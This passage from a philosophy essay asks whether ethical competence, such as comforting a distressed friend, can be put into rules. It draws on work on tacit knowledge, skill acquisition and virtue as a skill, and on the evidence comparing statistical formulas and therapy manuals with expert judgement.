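On the station platform, Ben starts to tell Anna what the surgeon said, and his voice weakens in the middle of a sentence. Anna, who has been speaking up over the noise of the trains, lowers her voice.

An intellectualist can say that Anna knows two facts: that now is the moment to lower her voice, and that this is a way of doing it that will help. Stanley describes a punch-drunk boxer who acts out his style and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw", meaning a left-hander. The boxer has, in a sense, put his knowledge into words. But someone who had only those words would learn nothing about boxing, just as someone who read "Anna knew that this was the way" would learn nothing about comforting.

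A writer could try to replace "now" and "this" with a description: "When your friend's voice begins to shake, lower your own, but not so much that you sound sorry for him." A reader can know that this is good advice and still notice the shake too late, or whisper in a way that makes Ben feel like a patient. If the reader can't hear the difference between a quiet voice and a pitying one, they don't grasp the fact as Anna does. So even if all know-how is knowledge of facts, people may be able to grasp some of those facts practically only if they already have the skill. Intellectualism therefore doesn't show that anyone could learn to comfort people from written advice.

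It doesn't show that written instructions are useless either. If Pavese is right, instructions work when they break a task into steps the reader can already do. "Whisk the egg whites" is enough for someone who can whisk. Nearly every adult can lower their voice, and many would hear Ben's voice go thin, so some people may only need to read that lowering their voice is worth doing. Others would need hours of practice with someone who could tell them how they sound.

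Piñeros Glasscock, in *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, explains why being told how to do something usually can't replace practice. A beginner has watched a teacher make paella and has made it once with help. Today she makes it correctly on her own. She seems to be making it on purpose, and people can do on purpose only what they know how to do. But if she already knows how, she can't still be learning. Piñeros Glasscock's solution is that know-how comes in degrees, so she can partly know how to make paella while still learning. As she practises, her idea of the dish and her ability to cook it develop together, whereas someone who only hears a description gets just the idea.

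"Now" and "this" also involve different parts of ethical competence. Getting the tone right is a practical skill, like swimming, whereas recognising the moment takes context-sensitive judgement. The debate about know-how has mostly used examples such as swimming and cycling, so it is more relevant to tone than to timing. It provides good support for claim (d), that a complete description wouldn't give its reader the ability, but that claim could be true even if the rulebook were finished.

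### Knowing more than one can say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people have but can't express. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cyclists, who can stay upright without being able to say how, and may even be wrong about how they do it. Similarly, he thinks we can recognise a mood in someone's face while identifying its signs only vaguely. We may rely on movement as well as features. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

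Polanyi explains this by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on an awareness of it while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on his awareness of the bat. If he looks at the bat instead, he misses the ball. Anna attends to Ben's distress and relies on her awareness of his voice and pace, so she may have no list of signs to report afterwards. Polanyi thinks that attending to the elements of a skill interferes with it, and that attending only to them would paralyse it.

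Barbara Montero disputes the general claim, arguing that experts can think consciously about what they are doing without doing it worse. Polanyi himself allows that studying the parts of a skill can help in training, and that analysing a face can deepen our understanding of it if we then look at the whole again. Advice about tone might therefore distract Anna on the platform but help her if she had read it the week before.

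Anna probably didn't deliberate before she lowered her voice. Hasselberger (2017), in *Knowing More than We Can Tell*, treats such cases as a puzzle for the view that virtue is like a practical skill. If this skill is a kind of knowledge, we need to explain how a virtuous person uses it when she acts well without stopping to think. He rejects both Julia Annas's intellectualist account of virtue and the anti-intellectualism of Hubert Dreyfus, who thinks experts respond to situations without representing them in thought. His own account draws on Wittgenstein's remarks about noticing things before reflecting on them, and distinguishes knowledge that people can state in propositions from a broader understanding that still involves concepts.

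On this account, Anna can hear Ben as close to tears without telling herself that he is. If someone asked her later why she had spoken softly, she could answer, "He was about to cry", although she might not be able to say how she could tell from his voice. This seems right, and it shows that people can act for a reason without deliberating. An intellectualist could still call her understanding knowledge of a fact, since some intellectualists, following Robert Stalnaker, think people can have beliefs they can't put into words. The two sides would then disagree mainly about what to call her understanding.

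### Three reasons why knowledge goes unspoken

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge sound more mysterious than it is. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes Collins's explanation that Polanyi was trying to make room for things that logic and mathematics can't do. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins separates three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so. People may be keeping it secret, or it may not occur to them that anyone needs telling. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is held in a community's practice, and people acquire it by taking part.

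Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, says that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee". He also warns against assigning a whole craft to one kind. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. Comforting someone is similarly mixed, and its parts sort roughly like this:

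| What Anna knows | Kind | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Her silence hurt Ben when his marriage ended | Relational | Yes, in one sentence |
| People often say more on a walk than at a table | Relational | Yes, as a rough rule |
| How Ben sounds when he is upset | Mostly somatic | An engineer might measure it, but few listeners could use the figures |
| How to speak softly without sounding sorry for him | Mostly somatic | Partly, and the reader would need practice |
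| Whether a hand on the arm seems friendly or forward | Collective | For common cases |
| When a joke about a sick parent is kind | Collective | Only very roughly |

The first two rows are the easiest to underestimate. If Anna were away and another friend had to walk Ben to the station, a short message about his marriage might help that friend more than being a good listener would. Helpers who say their skill can't be put into words may be including a lot that they have just never thought to mention.

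The last two rows are the most promising for someone who thinks ethics can't be codified. A guide for people moving to a new country can say that friends there greet each other with a kiss. It probably won't say whether to kiss a widow one has met only once, and its advice will go out of date as customs change. This gives some support to claim (b), that no finite set of rules covers every case. But dictionaries also go out of date, and they still usually give people the help they need.

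### "Not yet" and "never"

The phrase "cannot be put into words" often means only that nobody has managed it so far. In one experiment Polanyi describes, researchers briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants began to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. The researchers could state what the participants couldn't, because they had a list of the syllables.

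Skilled work can also depend on tricks that nobody has written down. Physicists in Moscow reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, ring for an extraordinarily long time, but nobody in the West could match their measurements until 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a team in Glasgow succeeded after working alongside a Russian visitor. They learned to hang the crystal from a very short thread and not to waste hours pumping out the last of the air before a trial run. The visitor also greased fine silk thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Once someone had noticed these tricks, they were easy to write down.

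Other parts were harder to write down. Too much grease made the crystal wobble and too little made the thread stick, and the experimenters judged the amount by eye. Collins also says we have no exact language for how much care a job needs. He suggests that scientists could convey some of it by reporting how many months and attempts a measurement took. A hospice nurse could similarly tell a trainee how many evenings she sat with a patient before he mentioned his son.

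Polanyi has two answers to the objection that tacit knowledge is only knowledge nobody has stated yet. The first is that people knew how to cycle before anyone explained how they did it. This is true, but it may still be possible to state knowledge that nobody has stated. The second is that a pupil always has to use some intelligence to follow a teacher's instructions. This is also true, but it applies to all teaching, from how to pick ripe strawberries to how to comfort a friend.

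Polanyi gave a formula for keeping a bicycle upright: the rider steers into a curve towards the side they are falling to, with a radius proportional to the square of their speed divided by the angle of imbalance. At twice the speed, the same imbalance needs a curve with four times the radius. No human rides by working this out, but Collins suggested that a robot with faster reactions might, and concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that what a robot does doesn't change how a human cyclist knows how to ride.

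Thornton's objection matters here because codifying a skill means writing rules that someone without the skill could apply. An exact acoustic description of Anna's voice would state what she does, but an awkward friend couldn't follow it on the platform. He might learn from it over a month with a recorder and a patient teacher, but by then he would have acquired the skill.

Thornton also questions whether people who succeed without being able to say why always have knowledge. Some of the scientists who built an early type of laser copied a short electrical lead from a working model without realising that its length mattered. Their lasers worked, but it is odd to say that they knew to keep the lead short. A nurse who always sits down beside the bed because her first supervisor did may be in the same position. If a researcher later finds that sitting down helps patients talk, the researcher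 has discovered something new rather than put the nurse's knowledge into words.

It is therefore much easier to show that people haven't stated something than that they never could. Even Collins allows that a genius might one day explain how societies work and make collective knowledge explicit. If experienced helpers can't explain their skill, that is weak evidence that it can't be put into words, since the Moscow physicists also left out things they could have written down. The evidence would be stronger if people had tried hard to write the guidance and found that careful readers still couldn't use it.

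## Whether ethical competence is a skill, and how it is acquired

Defenders of the skill model hold that virtue is a practical skill, or is structured like one. Reading a driving manual carefully isn't enough to make someone able to drive, and they think ethics is similar. If they are right, McDowell's swimming coach needs no special faculty to know who should get the last place on her team, because she knows it the way an experienced driver knows when to brake. The comparison may also help explain how people acquire ethical competence, since psychologists have studied how people get good at chess, music and nursing.

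Many skills have good rules, but one well-known version of the skill model treats rules as something people outgrow.

### From novice to expert

In 1980 the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, divided the learning of a skill into five stages. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, restate them roughly as follows:

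1. A novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise. A learner driver reads the speedometer and works out how far to stay behind the next car.
2. An advanced beginner also notices things that take experience to recognise, such as how drivers tilt their heads when they are texting, and follows maxims about them, such as "Keep back".
3. A competent performer chooses a goal, such as getting round a bend safely, and attends to whatever matters for it.
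4. A proficient performer doesn't have to choose what to attend to, because the important things stand out.
5. An expert usually sees at once what to do as well, and does it without deliberating.

The sixth stage in their title is mastery, which only highly motivated people reach.

A novice at comforting people might follow the rule "Telephone a bereaved friend within a week", which takes no experience to apply. An advanced beginner might follow the maxim "Change the subject if his voice tightens", which is useless to someone who doesn't know what a tight voice sounds like. Rousse and Dreyfus say the same about the smell of burning olive oil, which a teacher can point out but can't give a rule for recognising. This is another example of claim (c), that applying rules takes judgement. It is a weak obstacle to codification, though, since most people learn the smell after burning the oil once.

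Around 1990 the Dreyfus brothers applied their stages of skill acquisition to ethics. They argued that an ethics of principles corresponds to a beginner's reliance on rules, and so is less developed than an expert's response to each situation as it arises. They were arguing against Kant, John Rawls and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who put reasoning from universal principles at the top of his scale of moral development.

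However, the stages describe how people decide and don't explain what makes their decisions right. An expert driver who never thinks about the speed limit still breaks the law if she exceeds it.

People also start learning ethics before they learn its rules. A learner driver can study the rules before getting into a car, but a two-year-old who sees her brother crying may bring him her blanket long before she could follow the rule "Be considerate". If she had no sense of what hurts people, she wouldn't understand the rule. Rousse and Dreyfus allow for some of this, saying that even novices rely on abilities they already have, such as understanding mirrors, and that some musicians play by ear before they learn any rules. But if people usually learn moral rules after they have a good deal of moral know-how, it is misleading to call following them a beginner's stage. People may need moral rules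 most as adults, when they start to question how they were brought up.

Moral intuitions need checking in a way that driving reflexes don't. A driver who brakes too late soon hits something and learns of the mistake. A man who grew up in a family that laughed at people with stammers may find the jokes harmless all his life, and his reaction will feel as immediate as an expert's. The Dreyfus brothers wrote that an expert "spontaneously does what has normally worked", but that also describes this man if "worked" means that his jokes made his family laugh.

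Rousse and Dreyfus say that experts sometimes deliberate, but about their perspective on a situation rather than by calculating from rules. The mother-in-law in Iris Murdoch's example does something similar when she reconsiders her view of her son's wife. But she already suspects herself of snobbery, and someone without that suspicion may need a principle or a friend to make him look again.

### Whether experts can explain themselves

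Julia Annas, who did much to revive the skill model, expects more of experts than the Dreyfus brothers do. Annas (1995), in *Virtue as a skill*, compares ancient philosophers who likened virtue to skill with modern theorists who expect people to reflect on what they do, find the principles behind it and justify it when necessary. As Stichter (2007), in *Ethical Expertise*, explains, she takes from Socrates three requirements for a genuine skill:

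- An expert can teach it.
- An expert grasps principles that unify the whole field.
- An expert can explain and justify particular decisions by those principles.

Socrates called an ability that lacks this intellectual side a knack, and his examples included cooking.

These requirements exclude many people we would normally call skilled. Annas considers someone who became a plumber just by watching "old Joe over there". She admits that plenty of actual skills don't involve giving reasons, but replies that virtue resembles the skills that do. Stichter objects that medicine is almost her only example of such a skill, and that the Greeks disagreed about whether medicine rested on deep principles or on trial and error. He thinks Aristotle believed that skills in general rested on trial and error. If so, Aristotle rejected only Socrates's version of the skill model.

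Annas's later book *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) puts more emphasis on how people learn. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks virtue shares two features with expert skills, "the need to learn" and "the drive to aspire". A learner has to understand why the teacher acts as they do, and then try to act well in new situations rather than copy. Annas accepts that a practised tennis player or a generous person often acts without conscious thought, but she thinks they must be able to explain their decision afterwards.

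Matt Stichter thinks even this is too much to ask. His main example is a psychiatric nurse whom Patricia Benner interviewed. The nurse had more than fifteen years' experience, and doctors respected her judgement. She said that when she tells a doctor a patient is psychotic, she can't always justify it, but "I am never wrong". Stichter comments that she was probably wrong sometimes but was still reliable, and that she would not count as an expert on Annas's account. In *Virtue as a Skill*, a later essay with the same title as Annas's article, he adds that hospitals gave such nurses less power and status because people assumed that those who couldn't explain their judgements lacked knowledge.

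The nurse is a good example of someone who can't explain her judgements, but it is less clear how anyone knew they were reliable. Colleagues who agreed with her may have shared her mistakes. A chess master can simply say "I saw it was the right move" because he keeps winning. Stichter says we ask for more explanation in ethics because the stakes are high, success is harder to identify, and people disagree about who the experts are. Giving reasons may therefore not be part of ethical competence, but it is often the best evidence that someone has it.

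This evidence is imperfect, because according to research Stichter cites, experts' accounts of how they reached a decision often don't match what they did. This is a problem for Annas if she wants the explanation to show how the expert decided. It matters less if she wants only a good justification, since Anna could give Ben's manager an excellent reason for changing the subject even if she hadn't thought of it at the time.

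The two views imply different limits on how much of their competence virtuous people can put into words, but neither settles whether ethics is codifiable. If Annas is right, a virtuous person can state reasons for each decision and some general principles behind them. These principles are not a code in the relevant sense, because they help only learners who also practise, and Annas herself criticises theories that "mechanically tell us what to do". If Stichter is right, a virtuous person may be able to say very little. Someone else might still be able to say more, since the tricks of the Moscow physicists were easy to write down once an observer had noticed them.

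### Good motives and deliberate mistakes

As Aristotle noticed, a deliberate mistake counts against a just person but not against a pianist. Birondo discusses this contrast and two others in *Aristotle and Expertise*. A half-hearted effort and a bad motive also seem to count against a person's virtue but not against their skill.

The usual reply, from the philosopher Gary Watson, is that someone who plays a lazy game of tennis is no less skilled than before but may not be a good tennis player overall, because a good player is also committed to the game. Stichter uses this to argue that virtue and skill are alike when we judge the performer instead of the performance. For example, a surgeon who operates half-heartedly is a bad doctor, even if she can operate well when she tries.

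The reply works only by separating the surgeon's skill from her commitment. A just person corresponds to the good doctor, who has both, so virtue is a skill plus commitment. Birondo tries to avoid this by arguing that real expertise includes commitment. He tells an apparently true story about the basketball player Samuel Dalembert, who learned before the last game of a season that he would earn a $50,000 bonus if he got eighteen more rebounds. He had been averaging 8.6 a game, and he got all eighteen by half-time. Birondo thinks this counts against Dalembert's expertise, because money was his only reason for playing so well. Most fans would probably say it showed how expert he was and counted against his attitude in the other games.

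Stichter also points out that expertise requires strong motivation, because it takes years of hard practice. But a fraudster could be highly motivated to practise sounding sympathetic to widows for years without caring about them. The skill model explains wanting to do the right thing less well than it explains the other parts of ethical competence.

A related question is when people deserve credit for doing the right thing. In *Moral Worth and Skillful Action*, Horst (2023) imagines a chess player called Bobby who takes his opponent's bishop whenever he can. In one game this happens to be the right move, but Bobby deserves no credit, because he would have taken the bishop even if it had lost him the game. Similarly, Anna would deserve little credit for changing the subject in the pub if she did so whenever anyone was upset. One possible explanation is that she and Bobby both lack skill.

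Horst nevertheless concludes that moral credit depends on virtue, and that virtues and skills are different kinds of excellence. The example of the fraudster supports this conclusion. When he soothes a widow at exactly the right moment, his success is no accident, but he deserves no moral credit for it. Someone could reply that he lacks specifically moral skill, but that reply makes good motives part of the definition of "moral skill".

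### Set goals and Schuster's dilemma

Stichter regards virtue as different from other skills because someone trying to live well has to work out what matters. This takes practical wisdom about what is good for people and how different activities fit into a life. A chess player doesn't have to work out what winning is, and can become an expert without ever asking whether chess is worth the time.

However, many skills have vaguer goals than chess. Birondo points out that a doctor aims at health, but still has to decide what that means for an incurably ill patient who is suffering and asks to come off life support. Comforting people has a similarly vague goal. Anna wants to help Ben, but she has to decide whether that means getting him through the evening or getting him to ring his mother.

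A more serious problem concerns how we recognise success. Schuster (2023), in *The Skill Model*, uses the example of a fried egg. Sunny side up, it should have set whites and a runny yolk. A good cook is someone who can reliably produce eggs like that, and the egg isn't good because a good cook made it. In ordinary skills we define good results or acts first, and good performers by them. But many virtue ethicists, including McDowell and Annas on Schuster's reading, define things the other way round, so that an act is right because a virtuous person would do it. Schuster concludes that they face a dilemma:

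- If they keep virtuous people first, virtue is unlike ordinary skills, and they can't use those skills to explain how virtuous people know what to do.
- If they keep the comparison with skills, they have to accept standards of right action that don't depend on virtuous people, and they lose what was distinctive about their theory.

They can't avoid the problem just by saying that watching good people is the best way to find out what is right. A utilitarian could agree that this is the best way to learn, just as a beginner can learn about eggs by watching a chef.

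Schuster considers two attempts to avoid the dilemma. Jason Swartwood compares practical wisdom to the expertise of fire commanders, who must balance their crew's safety against that of residents and property. Schuster replies that these goals are complex, but the commanders don't choose them. Cheng-hung Tsai argues that skilled people do choose their goals, since a competitive swimmer and someone swimming for their health want different things. Schuster answers that a beginner who aims to swim one 25-metre length and succeeds still isn't a skilled swimmer, and that a selfish man couldn't become virtuous by adopting an idea of the good life that leaves out charity.

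These replies are convincing, but the dilemma affects only people who think that virtue makes acts right. On Leibowitz's reading, Aristotle thinks a virtuous person chooses an act because it is right, so he can accept the comparison with skills. The dilemma also doesn't show that rules can capture ethical competence. Schuster grants that no recipe, however long, contains everything a good cook knows. And telling whether a friend feels supported or only managed takes judgement, unlike checking whether an egg white has set, which anyone can do.

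In *A Deontological Model of Moral Skill*, Schuster combines the skill model with deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. He answers three apparent objections: that skilled people sometimes break rules, that mechanical procedures can't replace practice, and that following rules shows only competence. Earlier examples in this section suggest possible replies. A cook with a hot stove ignores the recipe's timing to get the whites set, so she breaks a rule of thumb to meet a standard. Ruth obeyed the rule against deceiving students when she told Sam the truth about his exam, but she needed skill to do it kindly, and learning to fulfil even a completely general duty well can take years.

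Other critics doubt that practical wisdom is needed, since kind people already know what kindness requires and fair people know what fairness requires. The Italian philosopher Mario De Caro and his colleagues reply that kindness and fairness are names for a single ethical expertise, practical wisdom, as applied in different kinds of situation. This fits the example of McDowell's coach, who had to consider Kate's feelings and Joan's rights together. It also answers the charge of redundancy, but it commits them to an expertise that covers the whole of life, and perhaps no one can acquire that.

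### One skill or many

Shepherd argues in *Practical structure and moral skill* that nobody could acquire moral skill in every area of life, because there are too many areas with too many different demands. Skills are specific to their fields, so a hockey player who takes up chess starts almost from nothing, and Shepherd thinks moral skill is similar. A ski patroller may be excellent at calming injured tourists, and a professor at encouraging anxious doctoral students, but each would struggle in the other's job.

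*The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy* (Dougherty, 2020) compares being virtuous to being good in a role such as doctor or cobbler. On this account, a virtuous person is skilled at living. A problem for this account is that a cobbler practises making shoes all day, whereas someone living well may chair an exam in the morning, visit a hospital in the afternoon and argue with a teenager at night.

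Shepherd accepts that people can have moral skill in one area, but calls even this precarious, because moral demands can shift outside the area where someone has practised. In an example he takes from C. Thi Nguyen, a professor discussing an essay with a student realises that the student is deeply distressed. The professor must then stop teaching and start comforting. Ruth needed to make the same change with Sam, but she kept acting as the chair of an exam. Shepherd compares moral skill to batting in baseball, where even the best players often miss. He also says he doesn't know whether he is a skilled parent, since a new school or a bad night's sleep can make whatever he has learned inadequate.

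The argument may understate how much carries over. The patroller knows how frightened people sound and how to stay calm himself, which would help somewhat with a doctoral student. But the argument does explain why someone may comfort a friend well and fail with a colleague, and it supports Blum's doubt that moral perception is one ability. Stichter reports that the psychologist Darcia Narvaez divides ethical expertise into as many as 84 separate skills.

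Stichter answers similar worries by saying we should aim first to make people competent, which is easier than making them experts. Shepherd asks why, then, we should talk about skill at all. One answer is that competence is a stage in learning a skill. We license drivers who are reasonably safe without expecting them to race, and most friends need only someone who won't make things worse.

### Habit, models and remembered cases

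When Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, he means that their feelings change along with their behaviour. A boy whose parents make him visit his grandfather every Sunday may go reluctantly for a year, then start to look forward to the visits, and later notice for himself when the old man is lonely. This kind of habituation explains virtue better than practice at a single technique does, because it trains what people want and notice as well as what they do.

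Repetition isn't enough, however. Rousse and Dreyfus think ordinary experience usually makes people experts at everyday skills such as walking down a crowded street, but Stichter reports that in most fields people reach an acceptable level and then stop improving unless they work on particular weaknesses and get feedback. He estimates that expertise takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours, of such deliberate practice. A hospice nurse who spent twenty hours a week comforting people could reach 10,000 hours in about ten years, while a friend who spent one hour a week would need 192. These estimates come mostly from fields such as music and chess, so they shouldn't be applied strictly to kindness, but they may help explain why many people comfort their friends all their lives without getting much better at it.

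Deliberate practice also differs from drill. In a passage Shepherd quotes, Stichter and Ellen Fridland, who writes about motor skill, argue that it produces actions people can control and adjust, unlike habits they repeat by rote. Fridland also objects to the idea that skilled movements are mindless because they have become automatic. If Anna had practised speaking quietly until it took no thought, she would be free to attend to Ben and could still raise her voice when a train came in, whereas someone who had only learned to whisper to sad people would keep whispering.

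Learners also need models. Annas says they have to understand which parts of a model's behaviour to follow and why. Suppose a girl sees that her grandmother always puts the kettle on when a visitor starts to cry. If she thinks the tea is what helps, she will offer tea to a friend crying at a bus stop who needs someone to wait with her. If she sees that putting the kettle on gives the visitor two minutes alone, she can give someone time alone without a kettle. Her grandmother may never have thought about why she did it, so the girl might have to work it out for herself.

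People can also compare a new situation with cases they remember, which Morton calls the Aristotelian way. Anna doesn't need a rule about silence if she remembers that her silence hurt Ben when his marriage ended, and that her sister once thanked her for not talking at a funeral. She has to judge which of these the evening in the pub resembles more, and some rule might still describe that judgement. But learning from cases explains how someone could become competent without anyone having written the rules.

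Remembering past cases helps a person only as far as they learned the right lessons from them. If Anna's sister was just being polite, Anna has remembered a failure as a success.

### When to trust an intuition about someone in distress

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to the question of expert intuition from different directions. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. Intuitions that come from experience feel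 the same as those that come from mental shortcuts, so the nurse's "I am never wrong" is not evidence that she was right.

Comforting people partly meets the first condition. An environment doesn't have to be fully predictable, since good poker players develop sound intuitions although the cards are random. Distress has some regular signs, and these are often more consistent in one person than across people, so Anna can learn what Ben's silences usually mean. But the low scores in Ickes's experiments suggest either that the signs are weak or that most people never learn to read them.

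The larger difficulty is feedback, which is only sometimes immediate. Anna saw Ben walk faster when she talked about surgeons, so she stopped. But he told her only months later that her silence about his marriage had hurt him, and many people would never have told her. Kahneman later noted that psychotherapists, similarly, see at once how a patient reacts to a remark but learn much less about how the patient is doing a year on. Anna therefore has more reason to trust her sense that Ben wants her to stop talking than her sense that the conversation will help him through the month.

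People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Bolger and colleagues linked better adjustment to support that the recipient did not notice. If people rarely thank us for our most useful help, we may learn to give more of the kind they notice. Shepherd quotes Daniel Jacobson's related objection that social approval teaches people to meet their neighbours' expectations, which may be mistaken. In a family that admires cheerfulness, a boy who jokes with his widowed aunt will get smiles from everyone, perhaps including her, and become more confident each time, whether or not the jokes help her.

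Practice and feedback are also hard to get at the same time. A volunteer on a crisis line may have hundreds of these conversations in a year, but she usually doesn't find out what happened to the callers. Anna will probably find out what happened to Ben, but she may have only a few such conversations in a year.

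## Where rules and protocols do better than judgement, and where they do worse

A crisis-line volunteer who never learns what became of her callers can't discover from experience which of her habits help them. A researcher who rings several hundred callers two weeks later can discover some of this, but won't be on the line for the next call and can pass the lesson on only as general advice, such as "Ask every caller about suicide". The best case for rules is that a rule can draw on far more conversations than one helper will ever have, and on how they turned out. The rule also stays the same at the end of a night shift, when the volunteer may be tired enough to forget to ask about suicide, or may persuade herself that this caller sounds too cheerful to need the question.

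### Formulas against experts

The best-known evidence for this case comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will break the terms of his release. Its members can read his file, discuss it and form an impression, which Meehl called the clinical method. Or a clerk can use an equation to make the prediction from a few facts, such as the prisoner's age and number of convictions. Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared the two methods for predicting outcomes such as parole violations and academic performance. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, the statistical predictions were consistently better than those of skilled people. Daniel Kahneman recalls that clinical psychologists responded with "hostility and disbelief".

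Later research mostly supported Meehl. By 1996 there were 136 studies, and Grove and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the clinical one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two methods were about equally accurate. When accuracy is similar, a formula still has the advantage of costing much less than a committee.

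Part of the explanation is that experts are inconsistent. A psychologist who reads the same file in March and again in June may take the patient's drinking more seriously the second time. Researchers can estimate how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy by finding the equation that best reproduces an expert's past judgements, then using it to make the predictions. The equation keeps the expert's usual weighting of the evidence but removes the day-to-day variation. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* collects comparisons of this kind. When four clinical psychologists rated 38 patients from three tests, the equations' ratings correlated slightly better with the correct answers than the psychologists' ratings did, by 0.11 for intelligence, 0.12 for control of feelings and impulses, and 0.03 for the ability to make contact with others. For nine doctors judging the risk of heart disease,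 the equations' correlation was higher by 0.07.

But the equations sometimes did worse than the experts, by 0.05 against forty family doctors deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant and by about 0.15 against ten clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests. An equation that only adds up cues misses any information in how the cues combine, which the experts in these cases may have been using.

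Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula reliably predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, experts think they have found such exceptions too often. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* notes that statistical models have beaten clinicians even when the clinicians could collect whatever information they preferred. If clinicians were good at spotting real exceptions, that freedom should have helped them more.

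### Predicting an outcome and answering a person

In these studies the researchers decide in advance what counts as a correct answer, and the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. The prisoner either breaks the terms of his release or he doesn't, whatever the board wrote in his file. No one could score Anna's evening with Ben the way Meehl's studies scored a parole board, because when she asks how his father is, she changes what Ben will say next, and she also has to decide what would count as helping him.

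A formula also needs someone to supply the facts. Someone has to hear that Ben's voice is flat before anyone can enter "flat voice" into an equation. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls the advantage of statistical methods small but consistent, and reports that several scholars want people to choose the variables and then have models combine them. Meehl's evidence therefore bears on how well people weigh what they have noticed, but it has little bearing on how well they notice things or carry out their decisions.

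It does challenge the third premise of the argument about distress, though, which was that cues interact and so a simple score seemed unlikely to work. Many of Meehl's experts believed the same about their own subject, but simple scores often did as well as the experts. Either the cues interacted less than the experts thought, or the experts couldn't make good use of the interactions. Even if no formula can capture the cues involved in reading a friend, most friends may not be able to use those cues well either.

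Formulas predict suicide badly, even though it seems a good subject for them because whether someone dies by suicide is a fixed outcome. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a review of fifty years of research which concluded that even the best-established risk factors "only provide a marginal improvement in diagnostic accuracy above chance". One reason is that suicide is rare even among patients. Suppose that 20 of a hospital's 10,000 patients will die by suicide within a year, and that a questionnaire flags 10 of them, misses the other 10, and also flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Only 10 of the 509 people it flags will die by suicide that year.

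For reasons like these, clinical guidelines advise against relying on such models and recommend a full assessment of each person's needs and risks instead. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes these guidelines and raises the question of whether clinicians' own evaluations are any more accurate. The failure of the formulas doesn't show that intuition succeeds. A volunteer who feels certain that a caller isn't suicidal is also trying to predict a rare event, and she has no record of her past mistakes. If neither formulas nor intuition can reliably identify which callers need to be asked about suicide, the sensible policy is a much simpler rule, which is to ask all of them.

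### Following the manual

Psychotherapy offers a more direct test of rules for helping people, because many therapists work from manuals. A manual for treating depression might tell the therapist to start each session by setting an agenda with the patient, and to review the patient's homework. Researchers listen to recordings and rate the therapist's adherence, or how closely she follows the manual. They may also rate her competence, or how skilfully she does so. Then they check whether her patients get better.

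Webb, Derubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, combined the results of 36 studies. Adherence correlated at 0.02 with outcome and competence at 0.07, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. Even if the competence figure were exact, competence would account for only about half of one per cent of the variation in patients' outcomes. Webb and colleagues warned that results varied so much between studies that the averages should be read with caution.

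Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, repeated the exercise with 62 studies. Adherence still had no reliable correlation with outcome (0.06), but competence now did (0.17), which would explain about 3 per cent of the differences in outcome. But a warm therapist may get good results for reasons unrelated to her technique, and raters may also find her competent. In the seven studies that allowed for such differences between therapists, the correlation for competence fell to 0.03. Results were more encouraging for measures that combined adherence with competence (0.15 and 0.23), although only a handful of studies used them and not all defined the combination in the same way. Competence may also matter more in some treatments. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric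 care* cites a correlation of 0.38 in cognitive behavioural therapy for depression.

Manuals may still matter, because nearly all the therapists in these studies had learned one and were trying to follow it. If they all followed it about equally closely, the small differences between them wouldn't explain whose patients did best, even if the manual helped every patient. Power and colleagues point out that clinical trials train and supervise therapists to reduce this variation, and that adherence might matter more in ordinary clinics. A therapist may also depart from the manual because her patient is getting worse, which would make departures look more harmful than they are.

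The evidence suggests that when therapists already follow a manual reasonably closely, following it more closely does little for their patients. The findings don't support judgement without rules, because "competence" in these studies mostly means skill at doing what a manual recommends, so a therapist who worked brilliantly without one would not score well.

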